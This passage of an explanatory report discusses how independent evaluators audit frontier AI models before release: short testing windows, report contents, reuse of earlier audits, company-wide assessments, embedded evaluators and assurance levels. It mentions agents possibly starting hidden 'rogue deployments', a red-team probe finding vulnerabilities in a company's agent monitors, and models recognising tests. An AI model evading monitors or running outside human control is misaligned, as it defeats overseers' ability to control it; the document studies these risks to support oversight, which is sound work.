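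The advice is less settled on when a reassuring result is enough to stop testing. Mougan and colleagues think a clear failure on simplified tasks can be sufficient to rule out elevated risk. UK AISI leaves open how far a lower tier of tests can replace a higher one, since quick tests may miss a real danger. Both views are about capabilities, and a quick test of propensity is harder to rely on because the model may recognise it as a test. In its 2026 risk assessment, METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment.

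A short window also leaves no time for escalation. If the three-day team gets a surprising result on Wednesday morning, the next tier takes another one to two weeks, so the team can report that the model needs more testing but can't do it before the deadline. Someone at the developer then has to decide whether to wait, which is why INESIA's question about who will act on the result is worth settling first.

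For that decision, Mougan and colleagues would weigh a developer's burden partly by how far the developer created its own constraints. By that reasoning, a developer that chose its own release date has a weak case for calling another week of testing excessive. Mougan and colleagues would also give considerable weight to continuing until evaluators are confident enough in the risk estimate.

UK AISI's tiers and the *Science* article rank tests rather than records, but INESIA's question applies to records too. A second person's recalculation of the main score could change the release decision, so it comes before a polished methods section, which probably couldn't.

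Nobody has yet worked out how much information a test must provide before a regulator can fairly require it, or how to tell when two tests are equally informative. Mougan and colleagues ask researchers to document both the burden and the effectiveness of their tests. An evaluator could start by publishing its own hours for the first table above.

### What a very short audit should still state

A report on a three-day audit can be brief, but it should give the time spent, the version tested and what the team did not try. It should also make clear whether the evaluator reached a conclusion. For the invented audit, this would be enough:

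The evaluator had access to the March 1 checkpoint from Monday, March 2, to Wednesday, March 4. Four people spent 96 hours on the audit, including 24 on elicitation. They ran 60 hacking tasks five times each and read 96 of the 300 transcripts. They did not look for misaligned behaviour, test the model with its safeguards off or rerun two tasks that turned out to be broken. The model scored no higher than the best public model. The evaluator had too little time for elicitation to draw a conclusion about the most the model can do.

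Without the last sentence, readers could take the one before it to mean that the model is safe. The last sentence also gives the reason, so readers know that a longer window would have helped. Apollo had a different reason for not assessing Opus 4.6, the need for new experiments, and an evaluator in that position should state it.

METR's recent reports contain good examples of each part. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR explained that it focused on capabilities rather than alignment because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. Readers therefore know that METR left out most alignment testing on purpose.

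*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes its scope and independence in only two short paragraphs. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

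Reviewers can also state when their findings stop applying. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) named the two versions it had received, dated February 11 and March 3, and promised to update the review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinions. An evaluator could make the same promise about a checkpoint in one sentence, but would need some access to the released model to keep it.

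### Testing a similar model early

Some work won't fit into even four weeks, but evaluators may be able to do it on an earlier model. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create danger through automated AI research or rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and runs outside human control. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max arrived three months later, METR could just ask whether it was still a small improvement. METR decided it was, because the model's time horizon was on trend and METR saw no risk-critical changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could access.

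Developers reason the same way. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This argument is strong for capability but weaker for propensity, because a less capable model can still have worse tendencies. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

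To use this shortcut, the evaluator also needs the full file from the earlier audit and the developer's account of what has changed since. That account may be hard to get because it describes how the company trains its models.

Small steps can also add up. Suppose an evaluator accepts any model whose time horizon is no more than 20% longer than the previous model's. After five such models, the time horizon could be about two and a half times that of the last one anyone fully examined:

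1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5

Evaluators can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last fully examined one, rather than the last released one. The comparison takes no extra time if they have kept the old results.

### Assessing the company instead of the release

METR has moved much of its work away from release dates. METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of a single model. METR lists nine evaluation reports on models for 2025 and only two so far for 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In 2026 it also did two broader risk assessments, one from February to March and another from August to October.

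The first assessment covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR studied whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning they would run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR considers periodic assessments much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of one model at its public release.

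One reason is that such risks depend on a company's monitoring as well as its models. METR's *Updates* describe a staff member spending three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and finding several new vulnerabilities. METR had the same amount of time for GPT-5. But a flaw in a monitoring system can matter for several successive models, so the work doesn't go out of date with each release.

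The findings can still be old by the time the public reads them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, examined Anthropic's assessment of the models Anthropic had on July 15, 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a warning is much more useful before the next model arrives, but METR had already published its evaluation of Opus 5.5 in September.

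Putting evaluators inside the company could shorten that gap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators observing models during training and talking directly to staff. Embedded evaluators could record a decision on the day someone made it, which an outsider with eight days can't do.

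Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity for this arrangement. No standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

It also removes some of the time pressure but adds secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside reader has to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

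### How deep can an audit go?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The last column below is an inference from what each level covers.

| Level | Access and scope | Feasibility | Could it fit before a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly covers one system | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline | Yes |
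| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Only if most of the work comes earlier |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | No |

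METR's two company-level assessments, the nearest public guide to how long an AAL-2 audit might take, ran over two and three calendar months. At that pace, a developer that wanted an AAL-2 audit before each release would have to wait months or start long before the model was finished. Even a 20-day window is therefore mainly suited to AAL-1, and a three-day audit reaches that level only for a narrow question.

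### When the released model is different

The main drawback of moving work earlier is that evaluators may examine a different model from the one released. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the surrounding software. They want evaluators to list the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. They propose examining slow-changing things, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at intervals, reviewing major changes when they happen, and monitoring fast-changing systems continuously.

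For a single release, an evaluator can check some of the difference between an early checkpoint and the final model with a short comparison. Suppose the checkpoint succeeded in 40% of 200 runs on the ten tasks most relevant to the main finding, and the evaluator repeats those runs overnight on the final model. A success rate of 55% would be about three standard errors higher, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A rate of 45% would be only one standard error higher, so a change that small could go unnoticed. Reading the failures and writing up the comparison might take two person-days. Even the three-day team would have time for that if it had done the rest of its work on the checkpoint.

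The comparison works for capabilities the evaluator already knows how to measure. It won't reveal a new kind of misbehaviour that appeared in the last weeks of training, because nobody has written a test for it. Early work also makes little sense when the final model is a large advance on everything before it.
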